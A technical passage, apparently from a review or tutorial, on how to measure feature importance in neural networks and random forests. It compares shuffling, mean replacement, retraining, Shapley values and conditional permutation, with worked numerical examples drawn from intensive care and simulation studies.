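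To estimate the sampling noise, Mi and colleagues record how much the loss rises for each held-out example. The standard error of the score is the standard deviation of these rises divided by the square root of the number of examples. If the average rise is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.4, then 400 test patients, as in the intensive care study of Chang and colleagues, give a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.06. With 4,000 patients, the interval would run from about 0.008 to 0.032. To decide whether one feature ranks above another, it is better to compute an interval for the difference between their rises on the same patients than to check whether their separate intervals overlap.

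Data held back for scoring can't be used for training, so Mi and colleagues use cross-fitting. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until each part has been held out once. Their simulations had 100 features, only five of which affected the outcome. With independent features and 1,000 examples, their test on deep networks wrongly flagged about 5% of the irrelevant features, the expected rate at the usual 5% threshold. The built-in test for random forests flagged about 9%. But even a 5% rate means about five false discoveries among 95 irrelevant features. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for feature importance, therefore recommend correcting for the number of features tested.

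Confidence intervals of this kind apply to one fixed network. More test data give a more precise measure of its reliance on each input, including any reliance it acquired by mistake. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* shows that, in a linear model with a fixed training set, the shuffling score of an irrelevant feature that correlates with relevant ones does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. Similarly, when Mi and colleagues raised the correlation within groups of ten features to 0.8 in simulations, their test flagged 19% of the irrelevant features in groups that also contained a relevant one with 1,000 examples, and 21% with 5,000.

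To learn which inputs networks of a given type usually rely on, one has to retrain with new random seeds and new samples of the data. Burk and colleagues cite recommendations of 10 to 15 resamples, or of 25 that each use 90% of the data for training. Because these training sets overlap, the scores are positively correlated and the ordinary standard error is too small. A standard correction by Nadeau and Bengio adds the ratio of test to training examples to the usual variance factor of 1/m, where m is the number of resamples. With 25 resamples and a 90/10 split, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.04 + 1/9, or about 0.15, which nearly doubles the standard error.

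Some studies combine several kinds of noise in one rule. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025), on breast cancer, shuffled each feature five times in each of five held-out parts, giving 25 estimates per feature. It called a feature stable if the 2.5th percentile of the estimates was above zero and at least 80% of them were positive. With 25 estimates, the first condition requires at least 24 to be positive, so the 80% condition has no effect. The estimates also come from only five trained models, so they provide less information about training noise than estimates from 25 separately trained models would.

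### How far rankings vary between training runs

Networks with the same loss can rely on different features, as in the example of the two thermometers. Most recent measurements of this difference use SHAP or gradients rather than shuffling, so they are only a rough guide to how much shuffling scores vary between such networks.

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained networks to recognise influenza infection from the molecules in human lung cells. They used all the data at every training step, so only the initial weights and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, differed between runs. The molecules with the best average ranks stayed mostly in the upper half, but their ranks in single runs ranged from the top 1% down towards the middle. Some molecules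 ranked among the most important in one run and below the median in another. Claborne and colleagues recommend training several times and inspecting the spread of each feature's ranks.

The variation can be much smaller. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), rankings from different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.909 for a neural network trained on elite football data, and 0.990 for a random forest. Even with a correlation of 0.909, the top few features can change between seeds, and these are often the ones people care about.

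With very little data, the ranking can be close to arbitrary. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features from 13 coral samples, and found that the selection depended on the initial weights and not on any signal in the data. Earlier versions reported that proteins mattered more than gene transcripts, but the final version states that this result is not evidence about biology.

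One remedy is to train several networks and average their scores. Another is to average their predictions and score the ensemble as one model. The results can differ. If one network uses only thermometer A and another only thermometer B, their mean replacement scores for A are 4 and 0, which average 2. The ensemble gives each thermometer a weight of ½, so its score for A is 1.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, found that scoring the ensemble is clearly more accurate when the scores are based on retraining. In their tests with different random seeds, the advantage was larger for neural networks than for random forests, which they attribute to the networks' greater sensitivity to their initial weights. For shuffling, their theory predicts little difference between the two remedies, provided the features do not depend on each other too strongly,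 as identical thermometers do. If only one network will be used, an auditor still needs that network's own score.

### Reliance across all good models

Fisher and colleagues consider every model that predicts well. They start with model reliance, the ratio of a single model's shuffled loss to its ordinary loss. The shuffled loss is averaged over all pairs of examples, as in the exact shuffling score, except that no example is paired with its own value, which leaves N(N − 1) pairs. Including those pairings would multiply the rise in loss by (N − 1)/N, making it only 0.03% too small with 3,200 patients. If computing all pairs takes too long, one can split the data in half and exchange the feature's values between the halves, which takes N forward passes.

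Fisher and colleagues consider all models in a chosen class whose expected loss is within a margin ε of a reference model's. They call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. If the lowest reliance on a feature is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. Dropping a feature increases the loss only slightly if even the highest reliance on it is low.

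In the example of the two thermometers with small measurement errors, suppose the class contains every weighted average of the two, and the reference model weights them equally and has a loss of 0.005. A margin of 0.005 then includes every model from one that uses only A to one that uses only B. Across these models, reliance on A ranges from 1 (no reliance) to 801, as does reliance on B. Reliance on the pair, shuffled together, ranges from 801 to 1,601, so a model within the margin can ignore either thermometer but must use at least one.

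Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute this range for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from similarities between examples. They left neural networks as an open problem, because finding the extremes means searching through all networks with a low loss. A practical substitute is to train many networks, keep those with nearly the lowest held-out loss, and report the lowest and highest score of each feature. This range is likely to be too narrow, because ordinary training is not designed to find the extremes. For example, a linear model trained by small steps from weights near zero would give both thermometers about equal weight every time, so the scores would barely vary, even though a model with only one thermometer predicts almost as well.

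## Retraining without the feature, and why its score differs

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes shuffling as a way to mimic a feature's absence from the model. Retraining without the feature actually removes it, but takes much more computation. It often gives a different ranking, because the new network can recover some of the lost information from the remaining features.

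### The retraining score

Let g be a network trained on the same examples and with the same settings as the original network f, but without the feature. The retraining score is

R = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, g(rᵢ)) − L₀

where L₀ is again the loss of the original network. To rank all the features:

1. Train a network on all p features and record its loss L₀.
2. Delete one feature from the data and train a new network.
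3. Record the new network's loss on the same examples and subtract L₀.
4. Put the feature back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one.

This takes p + 1 trainings, which makes 38 for the intensive care network, or 190 with cross-fitting in five parts.

Comparing two separately trained networks also adds noise. If a network's loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.007. That is enough to hide the effect of a feature whose removal raises the loss by 0.005. Averaging ten networks of each kind reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.002, but requires 380 training runs in total.

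The score is also called LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out), the name used in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016). Their version measures the rise in absolute error on examples held back from training, and summarises it by its mean or median. The median is less sensitive to extreme errors and allows tests that assume almost nothing about the data. But it can understate the importance of a feature that matters a great deal for a few people, such as the troponin test, which few of the intensive care patients had.

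In one demonstration, Lei and colleagues generated 200 examples with 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. They used the lasso, a linear method that gives many features a weight of exactly zero. Trained on half the examples, it gave nonzero weights to 17 features, including all five that affected the outcome. They then retrained it 17 times, leaving out a different one of these features each time. On the other half of the examples, the confidence intervals for the median rise in error were well above zero for those five features and close to zero for the other 12. The remaining 483 features needed no retraining, because removing a feature with zero weight normally leaves the fit unchanged. This shortcut rarely applies to neural networks, because they rarely give an input a weight of exactly zero.

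### Shuffling before retraining

A variant, which Hooker and Mentch call permute-and-relearn, keeps the feature's column but shuffles its values before training the new network. The shuffled column has no relation to the target, so the new network has to rely on the other features, just as if the column were gone. But it has the same number of inputs and weights as the original network, which makes the comparison fairer.

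The two versions can differ when a network overfits. In the earlier hospital example, the network used admission numbers to memorise noise and had an error of 4 on new patients. A network trained without the admission numbers has an error of 2 if it has no other way to memorise individuals, so the retraining score is −2. But shuffled admission numbers still identify each training patient, so a network trained on them would memorise the noise again and have an error of 4, for a score of 0. The −2 is the relevant score for deciding whether to delete the column, while the 0 better answers whether admission numbers carry any information about length of stay.

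Hooker and Mentch compared this variant with ordinary shuffling on a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Many features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature looked important under shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the season and the month carry much of the same information. Someone choosing features by shuffling might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

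### The quantity that retraining estimates

A retraining score depends on how well two particular networks happened to train. The score estimates a quantity that *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines without reference to any network. This quantity, the feature's unique information, is the lowest expected loss that any function of the remaining features could reach, minus the lowest that any function of all the features could reach. It can't be negative, because a function of all the features can ignore one of them.

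With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among examples with the same feature values. The unique information is then the mean squared difference between the best predictions with and without the feature. Dividing this by the variance of the outcome gives the drop in R², where R² is the share of that variance that the predictions explain. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), which states the retraining score for a general loss, calls it, up to scaling, a version of R² that does not assume a linear model. Williamson and colleagues also cover classification accuracy and the AUC, and *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition.

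Real networks are never the best possible predictors, but near the lowest loss, an error in the predictions raises the squared loss only by the square of that error. Predictions that are off by 0.1 on average raise it by about 0.01, which is typically also the size of the sampling noise in the loss with 10,000 examples. For valid confidence intervals, the theory of Williamson and colleagues therefore only requires the prediction error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples.

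The usual intervals fail for a feature with no unique information, because the two networks converge on the same predictions. The sampling noise in their losses then cancels out, leaving mostly training error, which the intervals don't account for. Estimating the two losses on separate parts of the data makes the test valid but less sensitive. Williamson and colleagues also propose testing whether the importance exceeds a chosen threshold. That would suit a hospital, which has little reason to keep paying for a blood test that improves predictions only very slightly.

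### Why neither cheap score can be lower

Suppose retraining always reached L*, the lowest training loss that a network of the given design can reach without the feature. The retraining score would then be L* − L₀, and neither the mean replacement score nor the shuffling score could be lower on the same training data.

The proof starts with what happens when a feature xⱼ has the same value c in every example. Hidden unit *a* computes

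wₐ₀ + wₐⱼ·c + (the weighted sum of the other features)

The first two terms are both constant, so they can be merged into a new bias, wₐ₀ + wₐⱼ·c. A unit with that bias and no connection to xⱼ gives exactly the same output. In the earlier example of body temperature, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −37, holding the temperature at 37 is the same as disconnecting it and setting the bias to 0. The frozen network with xⱼ held constant is therefore itself a network without the feature, and its loss can't be lower than L*. Taking c to be the feature's average gives

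M ≥ L* − L₀

For shuffling, the average loss over all possible orders can be written as

(1/N) Σₖ [ (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(aₖ, rᵢ)) ]

Each square bracket is the loss of the frozen network when every example receives the same value aₖ. By the argument above, none of these N losses is lower than L*, so their average isn't either, and

S ≥ L* − L₀

The argument holds for any loss function and for a group of inputs shuffled together. It also holds if the original network is poorly trained, because all three scores subtract the same L₀.

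### When real scores break the bound

The proof does not cover a single random order, which could by chance leave most values where they were and so hardly raise the loss.

The network also needs biases that can absorb the constant. A convolutional network applies the same weights and biases at every position in an image, so it can't adjust them for just one patch. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem for mean replacement by defining retraining as training a new network with the feature set to its average. The frozen weights are then possible weights for the new network, whatever its design.

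Retraining may also fail to find the lowest loss. It can get stuck, stop too early, or accept a higher loss to keep the weights small if the training penalises large ones. Starting from the frozen weights instead of random ones helps guard against this, because training then begins at the mean replacement loss and would normally only lower it. *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) uses the same starting point to save time.

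The bound can fail on held-out data even if retraining works perfectly. Suppose a hospital's network uses a blood test correctly and ignores the admission number. As before, the blood test accounts for a variance of 1 in length of stay, and the noise has a variance of 2. On new patients, the network's error is 2, and the blood test's mean replacement score is 1 and its shuffling score is 2. Suppose also that the network retrained without the blood test uses the admission number to memorise the remaining variation in length of stay, which has a variance of 3. Its training error is zero, but its error on new patients is 3 + 3 = 6, so the retraining score is 6 − 2 = 4. This is higher than the other two scores because it includes the error added by overfitting.

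With unlimited data, the bound would hold for new patients too. A network with one feature held constant ignores that feature, so its expected loss can't be lower than that of the best function that ignores it. In practice, a held-out retraining score well above the mean replacement score is a reason to check the new network for overfitting or poor training.

### Compensation in a linear model

Mean replacement and retraining can give different scores even when no features are correlated. In the earlier example of a network that squares a feature equal to +1 or −1, the mean replacement score was 1. A network retrained without the feature would output 1 every time, so the feature's retraining score is 0, the same as its shuffling score.

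For independent features, squared error and a network that predicts as well as possible, the retraining score is exactly half the shuffling score, so the two rankings are the same. This is because the best prediction without a feature is the network's output averaged over that feature's values, which makes the retraining score the average variance Vᵢ. Mean replacement can rank features differently when their effects are curved. For the earlier target 1.6b + c², mean replacement ranks c first, while retraining ranks b first, with scores of 2.56 for b and 2 for c.

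Correlation between features adds compensation. The retrained network recovers some of the removed feature's information from the features correlated with it, while a frozen network can't adjust its weights to do so. Gao and colleagues work out the effect for linear models. If a feature has coefficient β and variance s², its mean replacement score is β²s², as before, but its retraining score is

R = β²s²(1 − q)

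where q is the share of the feature's variance that the best linear prediction from the other features explains. (They call mean replacement "dropout", which here has nothing to do with switching off parts of a network during training.)

The feature is the sum of a part that the other features predict and an unpredictable remainder. The retrained model can reproduce the predictable part by changing the other features' coefficients, so it loses only the remainder, whose variance is s²(1 − q). Mean replacement removes both parts.

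Gao and colleagues use the example

y = 1.5x₁ + 1.2x₂ + x₃ + noise

Suppose each feature has a variance of 1, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and x₃ is independent of both. Then q = 0.9² = 0.81 for both x₁ and x₂, so 1 − q = 0.19.

| Feature removed | Mean replacement | Shuffling | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.25 | 4.50 | 0.43 |
| x₂ | 1.44 | 2.88 | 0.27 |
| x₃ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
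| x₁ and x₂ together | 6.93 | 13.86 | 6.93 |

Mean replacement and shuffling rank x₃ last, while retraining ranks it first. Retraining without x₁ raises the coefficient of x₂ from 1.2 to 2.55, which recovers most of what x₁ contributed, but no other input can make up for the loss of x₃. Under retraining, x₃ ranks above x₂ only when the correlation between x₁ and x₂ exceeds 0.55, and above x₁ only when it exceeds 0.75.

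### Exact copies of a feature

When the features are exact copies of each other, q is 1 and every retraining score is zero. The mean replacement scores, however, depend on how the network happens to divide its weight among the copies, as with the two thermometers.

Suppose the target equals a feature with a variance of 1, and the data contain ten copies of that feature. A network that gives each copy a weight of 0.1 predicts the target exactly. Replacing one copy with its mean introduces an error of 0.1 times the feature, so the mean squared error rises by only 0.01. Retraining without that copy doesn't raise the error. Removing all ten raises it by 1, a hundred times the mean replacement score of any one copy. If the target also included 0.2 times an independent feature with a variance of 1, that feature would have a mean replacement score of 0.04 and rank above every copy.

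With two copies weighted 3 and −2, the mean replacement scores are 9 and 4, while removing both copies increases the loss by only 1. So a mean replacement score can be far below or far above the value of the information the copies share.

### Does shuffling overstate correlated features or understate them?

Researchers disagree about whether shuffling overestimates or underestimates the importance of correlated features. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* describes overestimation as a known problem, and *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) reports that correlation inflates the features' ranks. Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026), who use shuffling to interpret neural networks trained on mathematical data, warn in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* that it can underestimate the importance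 of correlated features.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the scores with different targets. A simulation by Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, makes this easy to see. The outcome is a weighted sum of 12 features plus noise. Four of the features have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the other eight are independent. For a linear model with the true coefficients, the formulas above give these values for four of the features:

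| Feature | True coefficient | Error removed by this feature alone | Shuffling score | Retraining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (correlated) | 5 | 128 | 50 | 3.3 |
| x₃ (correlated) | 2 | 121 | 8 | 0.5 |
| x₄ (correlated) | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ (independent) | −5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Shuffling gives x₁ and x₅ the same score, which is correct if the score is meant to measure the size of their coefficients. This overstates x₁ compared with retraining, which gives x₁ about an eighth of the score of x₅. But x₁ used alone removes five times as much error as x₅ used alone, so shuffling understates x₁ by that measure.

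Gao and colleagues compare the scores with those from retraining, so they find them overstated. Hooker and Mentch compare with the true coefficients and find that linear models rank correlated features correctly, while random forests and neural networks rank them too high. They attribute the high rankings to the unrealistic combinations of inputs that shuffling creates. Nicodemus and colleagues also found higher scores for correlated features in random forests. They argue that whether to call this a bias depends on the application. In genetics, high scores for the close neighbours of a causal variant may help to locate it.

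Robinson and colleagues say that shuffling one of two similar features may do little harm because the model can get similar information from the other. This is true of the network with ten equally weighted copies, but not of the network with weights of 3 and −2, because a frozen network can't shift its reliance to the other copy after the shuffle.

Shuffling can overstate a feature's importance, whether judged by the feature's true coefficient or by retraining. Suppose the target is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. A linear model fitted to 100 examples can't separate the two features well, so it often gives x₂ a sizeable weight and offsets it with the weight on x₁. The expected shuffling score of x₂ on new data is then about 1, whereas it would be close to zero if x₂ were independent of x₁. Retraining without x₂ would slightly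 lower the expected error, by about 0.01. More training data would fix the overstatement, because the expected score is inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, show how understatement arises. They hold each feature's covariance with the target fixed at τ and vary the correlation c among p such features, all with a variance of 1. If the features and the target follow a joint bell curve, the shuffling score of each feature is

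S = 2 ( τ / (1 − c + pc) )²

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, a feature scores 0.98 when it is the only one, 0.44 when there are two and 0.03 when there are ten. Each feature still predicts the target as well as before, but the model spreads its weight over more of them. Average scores from random forests with 2 to 62 such features followed this formula.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two features each have a covariance of 0.4 with the target, each feature's shuffling score rises from 0.32 when they are uncorrelated to 1.28 when their correlation is −0.5, and its retraining score rises from 0.16 to 0.48. Each feature partly hides the other's effect, so the two together predict the target better than their separate associations with it suggest.

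This affects pruning. Moody and Utans removed inputs in the order of a single ranking, whereas Gregorutti and colleagues recommend retraining and recomputing the scores after every removal. In their example, two features had a correlation of 0.7 with the target and 0.9 with each other, and four independent features had a correlation of 0.6 with the target. By the formula, each feature in the correlated pair scores about 38% as much as an independent feature. After one of the pair was removed, the other ranked first. In another simulation, with 200 variables of which six mattered, the best two variables gave an error rate of 23% with a fixed ranking and 4.2% with recomputed scores. Gregorutti and colleagues also mention an earlier study on real data in which the fixed ranking worked better.

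### Removing groups of features

Retraining without one feature at a time measures each feature's value only when all the others are present. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) objects that this misses the high value of a group of related features. In the three-feature example, the retraining scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 0.70, but the score for removing both together is 6.93. Dropping these two features because they rank lowest would therefore hurt performance nearly ten times as much as their separate scores suggest.

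The direct remedy is to retrain without the whole group. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that leaving out several features at once is conceptually no harder than leaving out one. Choosing the groups is difficult, however, because testing every pair of the 37 intensive care measurements would take 666 more trainings.

For linear models, Hooker and Mentch mention a correction that doesn't require grouping features. It divides the retraining score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the three-feature example, 0.43/0.19 recovers the 2.25 from mean replacement. But this correction only recovers the importance implied by the coefficient, and it is undefined for exact copies because both numbers are zero. Hooker and Mentch consider removing pairs of features and retraining the most reliable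 check. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) instead shuffles every pair in the frozen model and corrects each feature's score by an amount that grows with its correlations. This takes less computation, but since nothing is retrained, it measures how much one particular model relies on each feature.

One can also group features by their correlations, for example by clustering similar features, as *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* suggests. But correlations between pairs can miss some redundancy. Mean blood pressure is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so the two together predict it better than either does alone. It is safer to check how well all the other features together predict each one, which q measures in the linear formula.

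### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values avoid the choice of groups by considering all of them. Imagine removing the features one by one in a random order, retraining each time, and charging each feature with the rise in loss when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders. Sun and Raskutti write the same average as a sum over sets of features:

φⱼ = Σ_A [ |A|! (p − |A| − 1)! / p! ] · D(A)

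Here A runs over every set of features other than j, |A| is the number of features in A, and D(A) is the extra loss from removing feature j when the features in A are already gone. The retraining score is D(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

In the three-feature example, removing x₁ gives a score of 0.43 if x₂ is still present and 6.66 if x₂ has already been removed. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 3.54. The Shapley values of x₂ and x₃ are 3.39 and 1, so the ranking is again x₁, x₂, x₃. The values of x₁ and x₂ add up to 6.93, the full value of the pair. Ten exact copies of a feature with a value of 1 would each get 0.1, however the network divides its weight among them.

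But Shapley values also give credit to features that add nothing. Suppose the target equals x₁, which has variance 1, and x₂ is irrelevant but has correlation 0.9 with x₁. Then x₁ gets 0.595 and x₂ gets 0.405, because x₂ is a good substitute whenever x₁ is missing. That makes sense for measuring how much relevant information x₂ contains, but it would mislead a hospital that already measures x₁ and is deciding whether to pay for x₂ as well.

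Adding copies of a feature also changes the ranking. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important. Shapley values fail that standard too. If a feature worth 1 is split among ten copies, each copy gets 0.1 and ranks below an independent feature worth 0.2. Treating the copies as one group solves this, but someone still has to identify the group.

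Retraining on every subset of the features also takes far more computation. The 37 intensive care features have about 137 billion subsets, and each would need its own network. In practice, people sample a small fraction of the subsets, which adds sampling noise to the noise from training.

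## Shuffled inputs that no real example resembles

If a network receives both a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the network predict outcomes for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch use this example to explain that shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, because it forces the network to extrapolate to combinations of inputs unlike any in its training data. Retraining avoids the problem, because the new network only receives real combinations of the features it keeps.

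### The extrapolation argument

In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, two features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. In a sample of 2,000 examples, only one or two would be expected to have values for these features that differ by more than 0.5. Shuffling one of the features raises that number to about 500.

Some shuffled combinations can't exist. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026) describes how gamma-ray telescopes summarise each flash of light by fitting an ellipse to its image. Length is the ellipse's longer axis and Width its shorter one. Shuffling Width alone can therefore give an example a Width greater than its Length, and a model would still return a prediction.

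Training does little to determine what a flexible model outputs for such inputs. For example, a network given the two exact thermometers from earlier could compute A + k(A − B)². On real readings A equals B, so the second term is zero and the prediction is exact for every k. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, shuffling B raises the mean squared error from 0 to 192k². B's score is then 1.92 for k = 0.1 and 192 for k = 1, although the two networks make identical predictions on all real readings.

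Networks in practice also agree on their training data but differ elsewhere. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trained two networks to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π, one from x and the other from sin(x) and cos(x). Their training losses were indistinguishable, but only the second network can continue the wave indefinitely, because the output of the first must eventually flatten out.

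The shuffling score averages the loss over all the altered examples, so it partly reflects the model's arbitrary behaviour on examples unlike any real one. Hooker and Mentch stress that this problem arises only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. Shuffling independent features creates few unusual combinations, and a linear model with well-determined coefficients follows the same straight line outside the data as inside.

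Mean replacement also extrapolates, but usually less far. In the thermometer example, setting B to its average raises the error by 48k², a quarter of the rise from shuffling. In the simulation, a feature fixed at 0.5 differs from its partner by at most 0.5.

### Hooker and Mentch's simulations

The target in their main simulation was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

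where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated. Hooker and Mentch trained a network with 20 hidden units, a random forest and a linear model on 2,000 examples, and computed the shuffling scores on the same examples. They repeated this with new data and averaged the ranks.

When the correlation was 0.9, the network and the forest ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficients. Both models also often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model kept the correct order.

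Ranks exaggerate small errors here because the first five features are tied. Each has a shuffling score of 0.167 in the true formula, so even a slight inflation of the scores for x₁ and x₂ puts them ahead of the other three. Overtaking x₉, which has a true score of 0.24, is stronger evidence because it takes a larger error. If the network's errors on shuffled inputs are unrelated to everything else, their mean square adds to the score, and x₁ passes x₉ only if the typical error is above about 0.27, a little over a quarter of the target's standard deviation.

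In a second version, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. As the sample grew, the inflation disappeared under weak correlation but only shrank under strong correlation, where x₁ and x₂ still ranked too high with 5,000 examples.

Hooker and Mentch used a simpler problem with 200 examples to see how the models behave away from the data. The target was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained 100 networks and mapped the standard deviation of their outputs. The outputs varied fairly little along the diagonal band where the data lay, and much more in the empty corners on either side of it. Hooker and Mentch suspect that this is similar to the way high-degree polynomials swing widely outside the range of their data.

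Random forests err more systematically. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples that fall in the same box as the new one. A box that reaches into an empty corner can contain examples from only one end of the diagonal, so some trees predict a high value there and others a low one. Moving an example into the corner by changing x₂ then changes the forest's prediction, even though x₂ is irrelevant.

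### Conditional replacement

One remedy is to replace a feature only by values that are plausible given the example's other features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues proposed this for random forests in 2008, by shuffling values only among examples that are similar in the correlated features. For neural networks, *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* describes a version that shuffles residuals:

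1. Train a model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature from the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the feature's actual value in each example. The difference is the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the examples.
4. Add each example's new residual to its own prediction, and use the sum as the feature's new value.
5. Run the frozen network on the altered examples and record the rise in loss.

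Suppose one patient's mean blood pressure is 92 and their other measurements predict 90, while a second patient's is 57 and their other measurements predict 60. The residuals are +2 and −3. Exchanging the residuals gives the patients pressures of 87 and 62, which still fit their other measurements. Ordinary shuffling would exchange the pressures themselves, giving the first patient 57 and the second 92.

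*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that this works if the residual is independent of the other features, as it is when all the features follow a joint bell curve. It can fail otherwise. If severe infections cause either high fever or a dangerously low temperature, a model that predicts temperature from severity will predict something near normal for everyone. The residuals will be large for severely ill patients and small for healthy people, so shuffling them will give some healthy people a high fever.

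Shuffled residuals can also push values out of range. If a feature can't exceed 1 and the model predicts 0.95, a residual of 0.1 gives an impossible 1.05. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this with a Gaussian transformation. They convert each feature's values to ranks, and the ranks to the corresponding values of a standard bell curve. They then shuffle the residuals on this scale and convert the results back to values between the feature's observed minimum and maximum. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if the transformed features follow a joint bell curve.

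A third method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A knockoff has the same relations to the other features as the original, so exchanging the two leaves the joint distribution unchanged. It is generated without using the outcome, so it contains no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. One feeds the frozen network the knockoff in place of the original and records the rise in loss. Borgonovo and colleagues also combine knockoffs with the Gaussian transformation.

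### The link to retraining

In a linear model, shuffling residuals alters only the part of the feature that the other features can't predict, so the conditional score is

C = 2β²s²(1 − q)

This is exactly twice the retraining score. In the earlier example with three features, the conditional scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.86, 0.55 and 2.00, so x₃ ranks first, as it does under retraining. Borgonovo and colleagues prove the same factor of two for any perfect predictor under squared error. Conditional replacement can therefore give the same ranking as retraining, without retraining the network. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, where they could calculate the plausible values exactly, conditional replacement and several forms of retraining ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation.

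It still requires a model of each feature, so the 37 intensive care features need 37 additional models. These can be simpler than the network if predicting a feature from the others is easier than predicting the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that training these models doesn't require outcomes, so it can include patients whose outcomes were not recorded.

They also find that the conditional score has an advantage over retraining when a feature adds no information beyond the other features. The feature's conditional score approaches zero if either the network has learned to ignore the feature or the feature model is accurate. The retraining score compares the errors of two separately trained networks, and these errors may not cancel. In linear settings, the bias of the conditional score shrinks with the square of the estimation error, while the bias of the retraining score shrinks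 only in proportion to the estimation error.

For features that do matter, the quality of the feature model is more important. Burk and colleagues' software includes several such models. The simplest assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but handles only numerical features. Tree-based methods also handle categories, though the most flexible of these takes more computation. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* warns that even fairly small errors in generating knockoffs can cause large errors in the scores.

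### How much of the gap is extrapolation?

A shuffling score can exceed a conditional score because the model extrapolates badly or because the two scores measure different things. In a simulation, one can separate these causes by also applying both methods to the true formula, which makes no errors outside the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's test in this way. With the true formula, the shuffling score of x₁ is 0.167 whatever its correlation with x₂, but its conditional score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The fivefold gap at 0.9 is therefore entirely due to the two scores measuring different things.

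The neural network explained 99% of the variance in new data, and its mean squared error of about 0.01 was as low as the noise allowed. Its shuffling scores for x₁ and x₂ stayed close to those in the uncorrelated case, so extrapolation added little to them. The random forest, which explained 85% of the variance, gave both features inflated scores.

This contradicts Hooker and Mentch's result for networks but supports their result for forests. The two teams used different training software, and a likely explanation is that Borgonovo and colleagues' network learned a function closer to the true one. But the true formula is linear, so a network that learns it well also tends to extrapolate well. A target with sharp curves or interactions would be a harder test.

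A simulation by Burk and colleagues shows both causes in one model. They generated 5,000 examples of y = 2x₁ + x₃ + noise, where x₂ did not affect y but had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The table compares their results for random forests with the values for the true formula, assuming that each feature has a variance of 1. The forests' conditional scores were computed using knockoffs.

| Feature | Shuffling, true formula | Shuffling, forest | Conditional, true formula | Conditional, forest |
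|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8.00 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.004 |
| x₃ | 2.00 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.87 |

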